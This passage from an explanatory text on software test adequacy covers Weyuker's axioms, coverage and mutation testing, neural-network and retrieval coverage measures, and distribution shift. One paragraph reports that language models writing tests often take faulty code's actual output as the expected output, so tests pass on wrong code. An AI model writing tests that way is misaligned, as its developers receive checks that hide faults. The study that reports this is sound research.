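After Howden's result, researchers mostly gave up looking for an ideal criterion and looked for usable approximations. Zhu and colleagues distinguish two notions of adequacy in this later work. In both, $P$ is a set of programs, $S$ a set of specifications and $T$ now the class of all test sets. As a *stopping rule*, a criterion is a function

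$$C: P\times S\times T\to\{\text{true},\text{false}\}$$

and the tester may stop when its value is true. As a *measurement*, it is a function

$$C: P\times S\times T\to[0,1]$$

and a higher value means more adequate testing. A measurement $M$ becomes a stopping rule as soon as someone chooses a threshold $r$ and declares a test set adequate if $M(p,s,t)\ge r$.

Most of the usual measurements are forms of *coverage*, the share of listed elements that a set of tests exercises. Statement coverage counts the instructions that the tests execute. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions, so it requires each comparison to come out both true and false. Path coverage counts complete routes through the program. For the fare program, testing only age 4 gives a branch coverage of 0.5, and adding age 30 raises it to 1. These two tests also execute every statement and every path, so a tester using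 any of the three criteria could stop there with the fault still in the program.

The rules testers ordinarily used to decide when to stop were worse. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, quotes Myers's complaint that testers commonly stopped either when the scheduled time ran out or when all the tests passed. A tester can satisfy the first rule by doing nothing and the second by choosing easy tests.

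### Weyuker's theorem

Weyuker listed eight properties that any adequacy criterion based on a program's code should have, and checked five existing criteria against them. Only two of the five had all eight.

- *Applicability*: for every program there is an adequate test set.
- *Non-exhaustive applicability*: at least one program has an adequate test set that does not include every possible input.
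- *Monotonicity*: if $T$ is adequate for a program and $T\subseteq T'$, then $T'$ is adequate for it too.

Some well-known criteria violate these axioms. Statement, branch and path coverage all fail the axiom of applicability, because some programs contain code that no input can reach. A tester who has covered 80% of the branches can't tell whether the rest need more tests or are unreachable, and no algorithm can settle this for every program. Non-exhaustive applicability rules out any criterion that can be satisfied only by testing every possible input. Monotonicity means that extra tests, even unnecessary ones, cannot make the testing less thorough.

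One might also want a criterion to require that the program pass all its tests. Weyuker calls this the *correctness condition*: $P(t)=S(t)$ for every $t$ in $T$, where $P(t)$ is the program's output and $S(t)$ is the output that the specification requires. She proves that if a criterion is monotonic and includes the correctness condition, then only correct programs can have an adequate test set.

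Let $T$ be adequate for $P$, and suppose that $P$ is wrong on some input $t$. By monotonicity, $T\cup\{t\}$ is also adequate. By the correctness condition, $P$ must then be right on every member of $T\cup\{t\}$, including $t$. This contradicts the assumption, so $P$ is correct.

Suppose a criterion of this kind accepted the ages 4, 30 and 70 for the fare program. It would also have to accept 4, 12, 30 and 70, but it can't, because the program fails at 12. So it can't accept the first three ages or, by the same reasoning, any other set. No incorrect program could count as adequately tested, and the axiom of applicability would fail.

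Weyuker concluded that the correctness condition does not belong in a definition of adequacy. A criterion should assess how well someone has tested, which is a different matter from whether the program is right. Her conclusion has a consequence for anyone who investigates a failure. If $T$ was adequate by a monotonic criterion and a later input makes the program fail, $T$ is still adequate by that criterion, and so is $T$ with the failing input added. When a twelve-year-old's parents complain about the fare, they show that the program has a fault. They don't show that the tester broke the rule about branch coverage, since the ages 4 and 30 satisfied it and still do. A manager who wants to blame the testing has to argue that branch coverage was the wrong rule for this program, and that takes more than pointing to the failure. (After the repair, the program is a different one, and its testers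 have to assess adequacy afresh.)

A program can be adequately tested and still be wrong, so an adequacy criterion is worth little as a guarantee. Pezzè and Young, in the textbook chapter *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007), concede that adequacy criteria provide no useful guarantee of finding faults, and that comparing the guarantees of a weaker and a stronger criterion is therefore pointless.

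Pezzè and Young defend the criteria on other grounds, arguing that a criterion is useful when a test set does *not* satisfy it. If no test executes a certain statement, the tests can't detect a fault in that statement, and the tester knows what to add. A criterion therefore loses much of its value once it becomes a target. They expect developers who must reach 80% coverage under time pressure to pick the simplest tests that reach it.

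Passing a test set that satisfies a criterion could still be good evidence that a program is correct, though not a guarantee, if such test sets tend to find more faults than others. Weyuker expected a program that passes tests satisfying a good criterion to be close to correct. Whether this holds for a particular criterion depends on the programs people write and the faults they make.

### Planted faults

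Coverage records which parts of a program ran, without regard to whether the tests would have noticed anything wrong there. *Mutation testing* measures the noticing directly. The tester makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the test set on all of them. A changed copy is a *mutant*. If some test gives a different output on the mutant than on the original, the test set *kills* the mutant, and otherwise the mutant survives. A few mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test could kill them, and testers leave these *equivalent* mutants out of the count:

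$$\text{mutation score}=\frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants}-\text{equivalent mutants}}$$

The second line of the fare program is `if age <= 12: return 5`. Here are six mutants of the program, with the tests 4, 30 and 70.

| Change | Ages at which the fare changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `age > 12` | all | age 4 kills it |
| `return 6` in place of `return 5` | 12 and under | age 4 kills it |
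| `return 11` in place of `return 10` | over 12 | age 30 kills it |
| `age <= 13` | 13 | survives |
| `age < 12` | 12 | survives |
| `age <= 12.5` | none, if ages are whole numbers | equivalent |

The score is 3/5, or 60%, although the same tests have complete statement, branch and path coverage. To kill the mutant `age <= 13`, the tester has to add the age 13. To kill `age < 12`, the tester has to add the age 12, and the original program fails on it because this mutant happens to be the correct program. The tester finds the fault by looking for an input that separates the mutant from the original.

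The original definition of mutation adequacy also required the program to pass all its tests. Weyuker found that this requirement can prevent any test set from being adequate, as it does in the example. Only the age 12 kills the mutant `age < 12`, and the program fails at 12. Weyuker observed that the requirement is not essential to the method and dropped it. With that change, mutation adequacy satisfies both applicability and monotonicity.

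She also used mutants to show that the same tests can be adequate for one program and inadequate for another that computes the same thing but is written differently. In her example, two programs return the position of the largest number in a list, or of the first such number if there is a tie. Both begin by taking the first number as the largest so far. The first program then compares it with each later number, starting from the second, while the second program starts by comparing the first number with itself. The lists (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2), (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) kill every non-equivalent mutant of the first program. But they don't kill a mutant of the second program that begins by taking the second number as the largest so far. Killing that mutant requires a list such as (2, 2, 1).

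Killing mutants is evidence that tests catch real faults only if two assumptions hold. *Software Testing* (2010), a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, lists them as the competent programmer assumption and the coupling effect. The first is that programmers write programs that are nearly right, so real faults resemble small changes. The second is that tests that catch simple faults also tend to catch complicated ones.

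In *How Verified (or Tested) is My Code?*, Groce, Ahmed and colleagues propose examining surviving mutants one by one instead of using the mutation score. Following Karl Popper, they treat a developer's claim about what a program does as a theory, which is better the more it rules out. A surviving mutant is an incorrect program that the tests don't rule out. It counts against the claim that the original program is well tested, even if that program has no faults.

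Their main example is quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. A tool called a model checker tried every list up to a chosen length and checked that each came out in ascending order. Groce and colleagues made 81 mutants, of which 6 would not compile. When the lists had only one number, 71 mutants survived, because a single number is always in order. With lists of up to two numbers, 26 survived, and with up to three, only 8. Two of the eight were plainly equivalent to the original, and five changed a comparison in a borderline case. The last was missing a line from the step that swaps two numbers, so one number overwrote the other. Given the list 5, 7, 2, this mutant returns 5, 7, 7.

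That output passed because the check required only that the numbers be in ascending order, not that they be the same numbers as in the input. The tool had already covered every list of length 3, so testing more of them could not have helped. The defect was in the check itself (the oracle), and measuring which inputs or lines the tests had covered would not have revealed it.

A surviving mutant refutes the claim that the tests are adequate only if it isn't equivalent to the original program, which someone usually has to establish by reading the code. When testing isn't exhaustive, the mutant may also have survived by chance. Groce and colleagues originally thought this made their method unsuitable for testing, but they now propose reporting how likely the tests are to kill mutants in a given amount of computing time.

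### How well the criteria predict that tests find faults

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) review the earlier evidence in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. Studies of real faults in small programs found that test sets with higher adequacy tended to detect more faults, and that mutation testing was the most effective. Later researchers often planted faults in correct programs, until Chekam and colleagues showed that such programs poorly represent code that was faulty to begin with. They also found that a strong form of mutation testing improved detection.

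Hamidi and colleagues then asked whether this holds when language models write both the code and the tests. Five models wrote 233,300 short Python programs for tasks with known solutions, and 73,785 were faulty. They discarded faults that at least a quarter of the available tests exposed and kept only the fault that was hardest to expose for each task and model, which left 6,066. For each fault and criterion, they built 100 test sets by drawing tests at random from a pool and keeping those that raised coverage, until each set matched the whole pool's coverage.

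They counted two things separately. A test *triggers* a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the correct one, and it *detects* the fault if the expected output written into the test also exposes the difference. The averages over all combinations of model and task collection were:

| Criterion | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
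| Mutation | 32.2% | 1.8% |

The choice of criterion made little difference. Hamidi and colleagues describe mutation as marginally better than coverage, but these averages don't show this, and mutation's advantage was mostly confined to one of the four collections. The researchers also suggest that planted faults resemble the mistakes of human programmers more than those of language models. If so, the coupling effect would not carry over to the models' mistakes.

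The gap between the two columns is more striking than the differences between the rows. In most cases where a test triggered the fault, the test's expected output was also wrong. A language model that sees faulty code while writing a test tends to use the code's actual output as the expected output, rather than the correct one. When the researchers gave the model only the task description, fault detection improved by around 6.6% on average, and in the best case it rose from 1% to 28.6%.

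These rates are low partly because the study excluded the easy faults. About 16% of all the faulty programs failed more than 99% of the tests, so any reasonable test set would have caught them. Coverage may therefore still be useful for finding gaps in a test set, but the results do not support the idea that a test set with high coverage has probably found the difficult faults, especially when the oracle comes from the same source as the code.

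### Assumptions that fail for learned systems

The theory assumes a specification that defines the correct output for every input, and the X-ray classifier has no such specification. It also assumes that the program always gives the same output for the same input, which is not always true of a language model, even at temperature zero.

Code coverage relies on different inputs taking different routes through the code. In the classifier, practically every film passes through the same multiplications and additions, so a single film may bring statement and branch coverage close to 100%. Some researchers count active neurons instead of lines of code. Mutation testing is based on the assumption that someone wrote a program within a keystroke or two of the correct one. Nobody wrote the classifier's parameters, and a small change to one of several million would probably alter no answer on the test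 films, so failing to detect it would be little evidence that the tests are inadequate.

The uniformity hypothesis also fails. In the experiments on adversarial examples, a classifier labelled one photograph correctly and mislabelled another that looked identical to people. The groups a tester would naturally sort photographs into are therefore not uniform.

Weyuker's theorem does carry over, and it creates a problem for a very common rule. The classifier misreads 500 of its 10,000 test films, so it can't satisfy the correctness condition, and developers replace that condition with a threshold. Suppose their rule calls a test set adequate if it has at least 10,000 films and the classifier misreads at most 5% of them. The original set just satisfies this rule. If the developers add the 1,000 films from the second hospital, with their 220 errors, the error rate rises to 720 in 11,000, or 6.5%.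 The larger and more varied set then counts as inadequate, so the rule isn't monotonic. It can't be made monotonic either, because adding even one misread film would push the original set over the limit.

The developers can avoid this by deciding whether the films are thorough enough before they look at the score. To decide, they need a list of what the films should include, and here they can't fully follow Weyuker, who deliberately left a program's intended use out of her definition. She argued that a text formatter tested only for secretaries may end up with programmers, who have a right to expect every feature in the specification to work. The classifier has no specification that describes the films a hospital may expect it to read. But for programs tested only for certain surroundings, Weyuker also suggested writing the restriction into the specification and telling the users. If the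 developers had done this, the second hospital would have known, before it installed the classifier, which machines and patients the 10,000 films came from.

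## Coverage measures for neural networks

A neural network consists of *neurons* in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by parameters, adds up the results and passes one number on. In many networks it passes on zero if the sum is negative. A few lines of code can run a whole layer:

```
def layer(x, W, b):
    z = W @ x + b
    return maximum(z, 0)
```

Here `x` holds the numbers from the previous layer, `W` and `b` hold the parameters, and `@` multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers. Running the network on a single X-ray film gives full statement coverage, even if the developers forgot to train the network and `W` and `b` still contain random numbers. Different films make different entries of `z` negative, but a tool that counts lines or branches does not record which ones.

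In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. Their testing tool, DeepXplore, alters images and keeps an altered image as a test if it fools at least one of several similarly trained networks. To guide the search they used *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ for at least one test input:

$$NC_t(T)=\frac{\big|\{n\in N:\ \max_{x\in T}\,out(n,x)>t\}\big|}{|N|}$$

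$N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the test set, and $out(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ for input $x$, rescaled so that the lowest output in the layer is 0 and the highest is 1. Suppose a network has a single layer of five neurons, and two films produce these rescaled outputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
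| Film B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, film A covers neurons 1 and 4, which makes 2/5 or 40%. Film B adds neuron 2 and raises the coverage to 60%. A tester who wants more would look for a film that activates neuron 3 or 5. With a threshold of 0, film A alone gives 80% and film B adds nothing, while with 0.75 the two films together give 40%. Nothing in the task determines which threshold is right. The correct labels don't enter the calculation either, so the coverage is the same whether the classifier reads both films correctly or gets both wrong. (This is equally true of code coverage.)

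### Finer measures

With a low threshold, a handful of inputs can cover nearly all the neurons of a network, and the measure then says little about any further test. Researchers have proposed many refinements. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on such measures and their uses. Four of the main ones are:

- *Multisection coverage* records the range $[low_n, high_n]$ of each neuron's output on the training data and divides it into $k$ sections. The coverage is the share of all $k|N|$ sections that the tests reach.
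- *Boundary coverage* is the share of the $2|N|$ regions outside those ranges, below $low_n$ or above $high_n$, that the tests reach. A variant counts only the upper regions.
- *Surprise adequacy* belongs to a single input and expresses how far the network's activity on it differs from its activity on the training data. *Surprise coverage* divides the range of surprise values into sections and counts the share that the tests reach.
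- *Neural coverage*, or NLC, has no thresholds or sections. It measures how widely the outputs of the neurons in a layer vary, singly and together.

Suppose neuron 1 had outputs between 0 and 12 during training, before any rescaling, and a tester divides that range into four sections. Outputs of 10 and 2 fall in the top and bottom sections, so the multisection coverage of this neuron is 50%. An output of 13 would fall outside all four sections and count towards boundary coverage instead.

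### The argument and the evidence

According to Guo and colleagues, this research is based on the assumption that tests are more likely to uncover errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour, as measured by coverage.

1. Activity inside the network stands in for behaviour, so inputs that produce new activity exercise new behaviour.
2. A test set that exercises more of this activity finds more faults.
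3. Therefore a test set with higher coverage is a better test set.

The researchers usually use "faults" to mean misclassified inputs, very often adversarial examples. These are failures in the sense used in earlier sections, and several of them may share one cause or have no cause that anyone could repair.

Neuron activity only partly reflects a network's behaviour. Very different inputs do tend to activate different neurons. But two photographs that look the same to a person can also produce very different activity, as adversarial examples show, and some kinds of output involve more neurons than others. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that certain classes had higher neuron coverage by default, and that altering images to raise coverage shifted the network's answers towards those classes. High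 coverage can therefore mean that the tests contain many examples of one class.

Most of the experiments concern the claim that tests that produce more activity in a network find more faults. In the papers that introduced the measures, adding an equal number of adversarial examples to a test set raised coverage, which seemed to support the claim. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that this also doubled the number of inputs. On a standard network, 5,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10 gave a multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, and adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%, so the earlier results could have come from the number of inputs alone.

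Chen and colleagues then held the size of the test sets constant. They used nine combinations of data and network, covering photographs, handwritten digits, driving scenes and spoken words. For each combination and each method of attack, they drew 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), with a random proportion of adversarial examples in each set. If the measures work, sets with more adversarial or more misclassified inputs should have higher coverage. The five measures that count neurons or sections of their output generally showed no moderate or strong positive correlation. One form of surprise coverage did better, with a moderate to extremely strong correlation in more than half of the nine combinations. This may be because networks often misclassify inputs unlike their training data. However, they found this measure unstable and its settings hard to choose.

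To raise neuron coverage, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard methods of making adversarial examples and added a term that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. They used eight networks for digits, photographs and driving to generate 2,095 test sets, containing more than 200,000 images in total. They then correlated neuron coverage with three properties of the test sets, in 64 configurations each.

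| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Images that look natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Answers spread evenly over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

In this experiment, the extra term competes with the attack for the same small changes to the image, so some drop in successful attacks is unsurprising. The result is stronger evidence against using coverage as a target for generating tests than against using it to describe tests collected for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn against making neuron coverage the objective, though they do not call it useless.

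Even if the correlations had come out better, it would not follow without further assumptions that higher coverage means a better test set. In the fare program, the age 12 alone covers half as many branches as the ages 4 and 30 together, yet only the age 12 exposes the fault. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, make the same point about networks. A set of only extreme cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves out the ordinary cases. They think a good test set needs both kinds of case. A tester who compares two sets by coverage alone would then sometimes choose the one that finds fewer faults, which would be the right choice if the aim was to check the ordinary cases.

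### The dispute over NLC

Kim and colleagues wrote their paper about NLC, which Yuan and colleagues had presented in 2023. Yuan and colleagues had drawn up eight requirements for a coverage measure, and NLC was the only one that met them all. Among other things, a measure should describe a neuron's continuous output without cutting it into pieces, take account of correlations between neurons, and leave the tester no settings to choose. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, the definition is

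$$NLC_l=\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\big|\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)\big|$$

and the NLC of the network is the sum over its layers. The covariance $\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)$ measures how far two neurons' outputs vary together. For $i=j$ it is the variance, the average squared distance of a neuron's output from its mean.

If a layer has just one neuron, NLC is its variance. Suppose two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is $(100+100)/2=100$. The tester now adds two tests with outputs of +5 and −5, and the variance becomes

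$$\frac{100+100+25+25}{4}=62.5$$

The tester has run more tests, but coverage has dropped by more than a third, which violates monotonicity. Violations like this are not rare, because a new test lowers the variance whenever its output is within about one standard deviation of the mean, as it is for many ordinary inputs.

Yuan and colleagues knew about the problem and proposed keeping a test only if it raises the coverage. But the result then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, the tests with +10 and −10 come first and bring the coverage to 100, so the tests with +5 and −5 are dropped. If the tests with +5 and −5 come first instead, they raise the coverage from 0 to 25, so the tester keeps them, and the tests with +10 and −10 then raise it only to 62.5.

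To measure how much the order of the test photographs affects the repaired NLC, Kim and colleagues computed it for three image networks on two collections, shuffling the photographs 20 times for each. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the gap ranged from 7.46% to 10.42%. These are the extremes of 20 runs, so two typical orders differ by less. Still, a developer comparing two ImageNet test sets whose NLC values differ by 5% would have to check that the order did not produce the difference.

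They raise three further objections to the formula. It has no upper limit, so a tester can't convert it into a percentage or tell when to stop. It also discards most of what the covariances contain. They give two examples of covariance matrices for three neurons:

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&1&0\\1&4&1\\0&1&4\end{bmatrix}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}4&0&2\\0&4&0\\2&0&4\end{bmatrix}$$

In the left matrix, neuron 2 varies with both of its neighbours. In the right matrix, neurons 1 and 3 vary together and neuron 2 is independent. The absolute values of the entries add up to 16 in both, so NLC is 16/9 for both. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant, which measures the volume over which the outputs spread and is 56 for the left matrix and 48 for the right. They acknowledge that this would not make the measure monotonic. Finally, because NLC adds up the layers, one layer can outweigh the rest. The last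 layer supplied over 89% of the total in every network they examined.

Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence that NLC works. Yuan and colleagues had judged coverage measures by whether they ranked certain test sets in an order fixed in advance, assuming, for instance, that 10,000 different photographs must score higher than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs. Kim and colleagues reply that this depends on what diversity means. In one check, they compared the average activity that noisy copies and the full test set produced in the network. The average for copies of 100 randomly chosen photographs was about 200 times closer to the full set's than the average for copies of 100 very similar ones. By this measure, copies of a random sample are not much less varied than the full set.

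Yuan and colleagues respond to the missing upper limit by arguing that coverage of networks is not comparable with coverage of conventional programs, and that developers should simply make NLC as high as they can. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC may be useful for guiding a program that generates tests, and they say the experiment on this was properly designed. A defender could add that sections and thresholds have drawbacks too, since neuron coverage in the five-neuron example ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the threshold. A team that always runs its tests in the same order will also get the same NLC each time, as Kim and colleagues found when they did not shuffle. Deep layers are known to represent more abstract features, so it may do little harm that the last layer dominates NLC, though Yuan and colleagues did not intend this.

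These replies justify using NLC to guide a search program, but not to decide when to stop testing. Two of the critics, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, helped devise a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic with four tests, and the order effect appeared in all three networks. Kim and colleagues leave open whether a continuous measure could avoid both problems. They mention the volume that the outputs fill, which can't shrink when someone adds a test but may be hard to compute.

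### Covering the inputs instead

A tester can also measure the test inputs, which requires no access to the network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues reported in 2023 that the diversity of the inputs was a better guide to faults than neuron coverage. Such a measure also gives the same value for a given test set after the developers retrain the network.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, also in 2023, proposed measuring which combinations of features the inputs contain. Images have too many pixels to do this directly, so they train a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into a short list of numbers called *latent features*. For photographs of digits, one feature might correspond to slant and another to stroke thickness, although nobody assigns these meanings in advance. The tester divides each feature's values into ranges and counts the combinations of ranges that appear in the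 inputs.

Suppose there are three latent features, each with a low and a high range, and the tester wants every combination of two features. There are three pairs of features with four combinations each, or 12 in all. One image covers three of them, one for each pair. Four well-chosen images cover all 12: low-low-low, low-high-high, high-low-high and high-high-low. If the tester instead wants every combination of all three features, eight images are needed. Kim and colleagues report that this form of coverage correlates strongly with fault detection. An uncovered combination also describes the kind of image the tester should look for. But the list of combinations is limited by what the autoencoder learned from its training collection. If that collection had no film from an old portable machine, the latent features may not distinguish such films at all.

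A small number of tests can also satisfy a measure of diversity. Kim and colleagues applied another method to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, which sorts inputs into clusters and checks how many clusters the tests reach. The best number of clusters was 40, so a tester could reach all of them with 40 of the 10,000 photographs, fewer than most people would want to test before releasing a classifier.

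### Faults planted in training

Mutation testing does not require testers to decide what to list, but changing single parameters of a trained network imitates real faults poorly. The tool DeepCrime introduces faults into the training instead. It imitates developers' mistakes, such as bad data or badly chosen settings, and trains a faulty network with them. Its mutants therefore resemble the faults that developers described to Humbatova and colleagues in the interviews. Each mutant requires at least one training run, and several if the tester wants to rule out chance.

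Kim and colleagues used DeepCrime to check another ranking that Yuan and colleagues had assumed, that the ordinary test set is better than a set of slightly altered images on which the network's answers stayed the same. The altered images were ranked lower because the alterations produced no errors. Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants for CIFAR-10. The ordinary test set killed 44 of them and the altered images killed 46. A difference of two mutants doesn't show that the altered images are better, but it doesn't support the assumed ranking either. The alterations move images closer to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the network is most likely to change its answer.

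More than half of the mutants survived each test set. This is more informative to a tester than any of the coverage figures above, because each survivor is a specific mistake the tests would have missed, unless the mutant is equivalent to the original. Kim and colleagues recommend judging coverage measures by how they respond to many kinds of planted or real faults, but note that there is still no comprehensive collection of real faults.

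### Language models

Nearly all of this work concerned images. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage measures to language models. They counted the outputs of each layer's main components as neurons and averaged each one over all the tokens of a text. The models ranged from versions of BERT with 110 million parameters or fewer to a Llama model with 7 billion, all small and old by 2026 standards.

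Their main experiment separates errors from novelty, which Chen and colleagues had shown to be necessary. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added either 5,000 copies with small edits that left the answer unchanged, or 5,000 with small edits that made it wrong, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage responds to errors, the second addition should raise it much more. For Llama-type models, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the harmful edits and 21.6 with the harmless ones. The average difference across all measures and model types was about 0.3 points. Most of the differences were statistically significant, but a tester could hardly use one so small to tell whether a test set is full of errors or harmless typos.

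Further tests could not raise plain neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25, because the original texts had already activated every neuron in BERT. NLC in its original form fell in all 13 comparisons when Ren and colleagues added the texts with harmful edits, as expected from the arithmetic with four tests.

The measures did better at recognising variety. On classification tasks, 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model ranked varied texts highest, a large set of edited copies of a small sample second, and a smaller set of such copies lowest. Kim and colleagues reject this kind of ranking as a standard, so the result is only as reliable as the assumption behind it. In a separate test, 30 of 33 combinations ranked texts from two classes above texts from one, as expected. The assumption behind this ranking is much easier to accept. Someone who can label only a few hundred texts might use coverage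 to choose a balanced selection.

Coverage also helped somewhat in generating tests. Out of 10,000 random edits, 1,589 made the models err. When the program kept edits that raised neuron coverage and built on them, the number was only 1,604, but with three measures together it rose to 2,045. Measuring coverage requires access to the inside of the model, which outside testers of most commercial systems do not have. Word edits also do not test for the failures that users of language models complain about most, such as invented facts or a plan that goes wrong in the middle. Ren and colleagues found that guided edits also lowered the quality of translation and summarisation more than random ones did, but they did not test conversation or agents.

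### Systems that look things up

Many products combine a language model with a search through documents. The software cuts the documents into short passages, or *chunks*, finds the few that most resemble the user's question, and puts them into the prompt. This is *retrieval-augmented generation*. If the search misses the right chunk, the model has to answer without it. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, propose counting the chunks that the tests bring up. If $C$ is the set of all chunks and $R_k(q)$ the $k$ chunks retrieved for the query $q$, the chunk coverage of a test set $T$ is

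$$CC(T)=\frac{\big|\bigcup_{q\in T}R_k(q)\big|}{|C|}$$

If a company has 100 chunks of financial reports and the system retrieves the same three for every test question, the chunk coverage is 3%, even if all the answers are excellent. Unlike NLC, this measure can't fall when the tester adds a question, doesn't depend on the order of the questions, and has a maximum of 100%. The tester can also read an uncovered chunk, decide whether anyone would ever need it, and write a question about it if so.

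Kim, Pasini and Tonella tried the measure on one collection of clinical records and four collections of financial documents, with $k=3$. All the available questions together reached only 13% to 38% of the chunks. To reach half of the attainable coverage, choosing questions at random took on average 1.7 times as many questions as choosing ones that bring up new chunks. This was expected, since the second method selects questions to increase coverage.

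They also examined whether faults turn up earlier than with random selection, using a score that is higher the sooner each fault appears in the sequence of tests. On the financial documents, the score was 10% to 25% higher than with random selection. On the clinical records, it ranged from about 3% lower to 22% higher, depending on which kind of failure they counted. The one decrease disappeared when a stronger language model wrote the questions.

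The way the researchers counted faults makes these gains harder to interpret. A language model scored most aspects of the answers, and an extremely bad score counted as a failure. Two failures counted as the same fault if the overlap between their retrieved chunks, the number in common divided by the number in either, exceeded 0.8. With three chunks per question, the overlap can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so two failures were the same fault only if all three chunks were identical, and any failing question that retrieved a new chunk counted as a new fault. This definition favors a method that seeks out new chunks, whatever the real causes of the failures. The researchers repeated the analysis with thresholds between 0.6 and 1.0 and found almost no change, but changing the threshold within that range could hardly have made a difference, because no possible overlap lies between 0.5 and 1. A fairer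 comparison would trace each failure to something a developer can fix, such as a badly split document or an unsuitable similarity measure, and count those causes.

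## Differences between test data and data in use

Radiologists at the second hospital found that the classifier was wrong on 220 of their first 1,000 films, although they had expected about 50 errors based on its held-out score. Perhaps their films differ from the ones in the test. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the training or test data and that of the data in use. Developers can correct a test score for some shifts by calculation, but for others they need new test data or new labels.

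### Three kinds of shift

The probability of meeting a film $x$ whose correct label is $y$ can be split in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the frequency of each kind of film, $P(y)$ is the frequency of each label, and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a film of a given kind has a given label. A shift can change any of them.

- In *covariate shift*, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The second hospital takes more of its films with portable machines, but each film still deserves the label it would have had at the first.
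- In *label shift*, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. The second hospital has more patients with pneumonia, but their films look like those of pneumonia patients anywhere.
- In *concept shift*, $P(y\mid x)$ changes because the rule that connects films and labels has changed. The second hospital counts mild cases as pneumonia, and the first counted them as clear.

Label shift can also change the best answer for a film, even though the rule stays the same. Suppose a faint shadow appears on 20% of pneumonia films and 5% of clear ones. At a hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the probability that a film with this shadow comes from a pneumonia patient is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.045), or 31%, so "clear" is the better answer. At a second hospital, where 40% have it, the probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.03), or 73%. A classifier that learned to answer "clear" for such films at the first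 hospital would usually be wrong about them at the second.

A shift in the data doesn't always lower a model's score. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small classifier of handwritten digits that got 98.7% of the ordinary test images right. It scored 92.1% when half of the images were corrupted, but 99.0% when the test contained a disproportionate number of zeros. A malware detector scored 99.2% on Android apps from 2017 and 96.3% on a test set in which half of the apps dated from 2018. If it still got 99.2% of the older half right, it got only about 93% of the newer apps right.

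### The same classifier with another mix of films

In the first section's hypothetical example, 300 of the classifier's 500 errors were on the 400 films from a portable machine. The classifier's accuracy was therefore 25% on those films and 97.9% on the other 9,600. Suppose both figures also hold at the second hospital, but portable machines take 27.3% of the films there.

| Films | Accuracy | Share at first hospital | Share at second hospital |
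|---|---|---|---|
| Portable machines | 25% | 4% | 27.3% |
| Other machines | 97.9% | 96% | 72.7% |
| All films | | 95% correct | 78% correct |

The overall accuracy is the average of the two group accuracies, weighted by each group's share. At the second hospital it is 0.273 × 25% + 0.727 × 97.9%, or 78%, which matches the 220 errors in 1,000 that the radiologists found. The classifier's accuracy on each kind of film has not changed.

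### When reweighting repairs the estimate

The developers could have predicted the 78% without a single label from the second hospital, if someone there had told them how many films come from portable machines. They would give each of their test films a weight, namely its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{use}}(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}w(x_i)\,\mathbb{I}\big(h(x_i)=y_i\big),\qquad w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{use}}(x)}{P_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

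Each portable film gets a weight of 0.273/0.04, or about 6.8, and every other film gets 0.727/0.96, or about 0.76. The classifier was right on 100 portable films and 9,400 others, so its weighted number of correct answers is about 7,800 out of 10,000.

For a label shift, the weight is $P_{\text{use}}(y)/P_{\text{test}}(y)$, which depends on the label. Suppose the classifier recognises 80% of pneumonia films and 96.7% of clear ones. Its accuracy is 95% if 10% of patients have pneumonia, but falls to 90% if 40% do.

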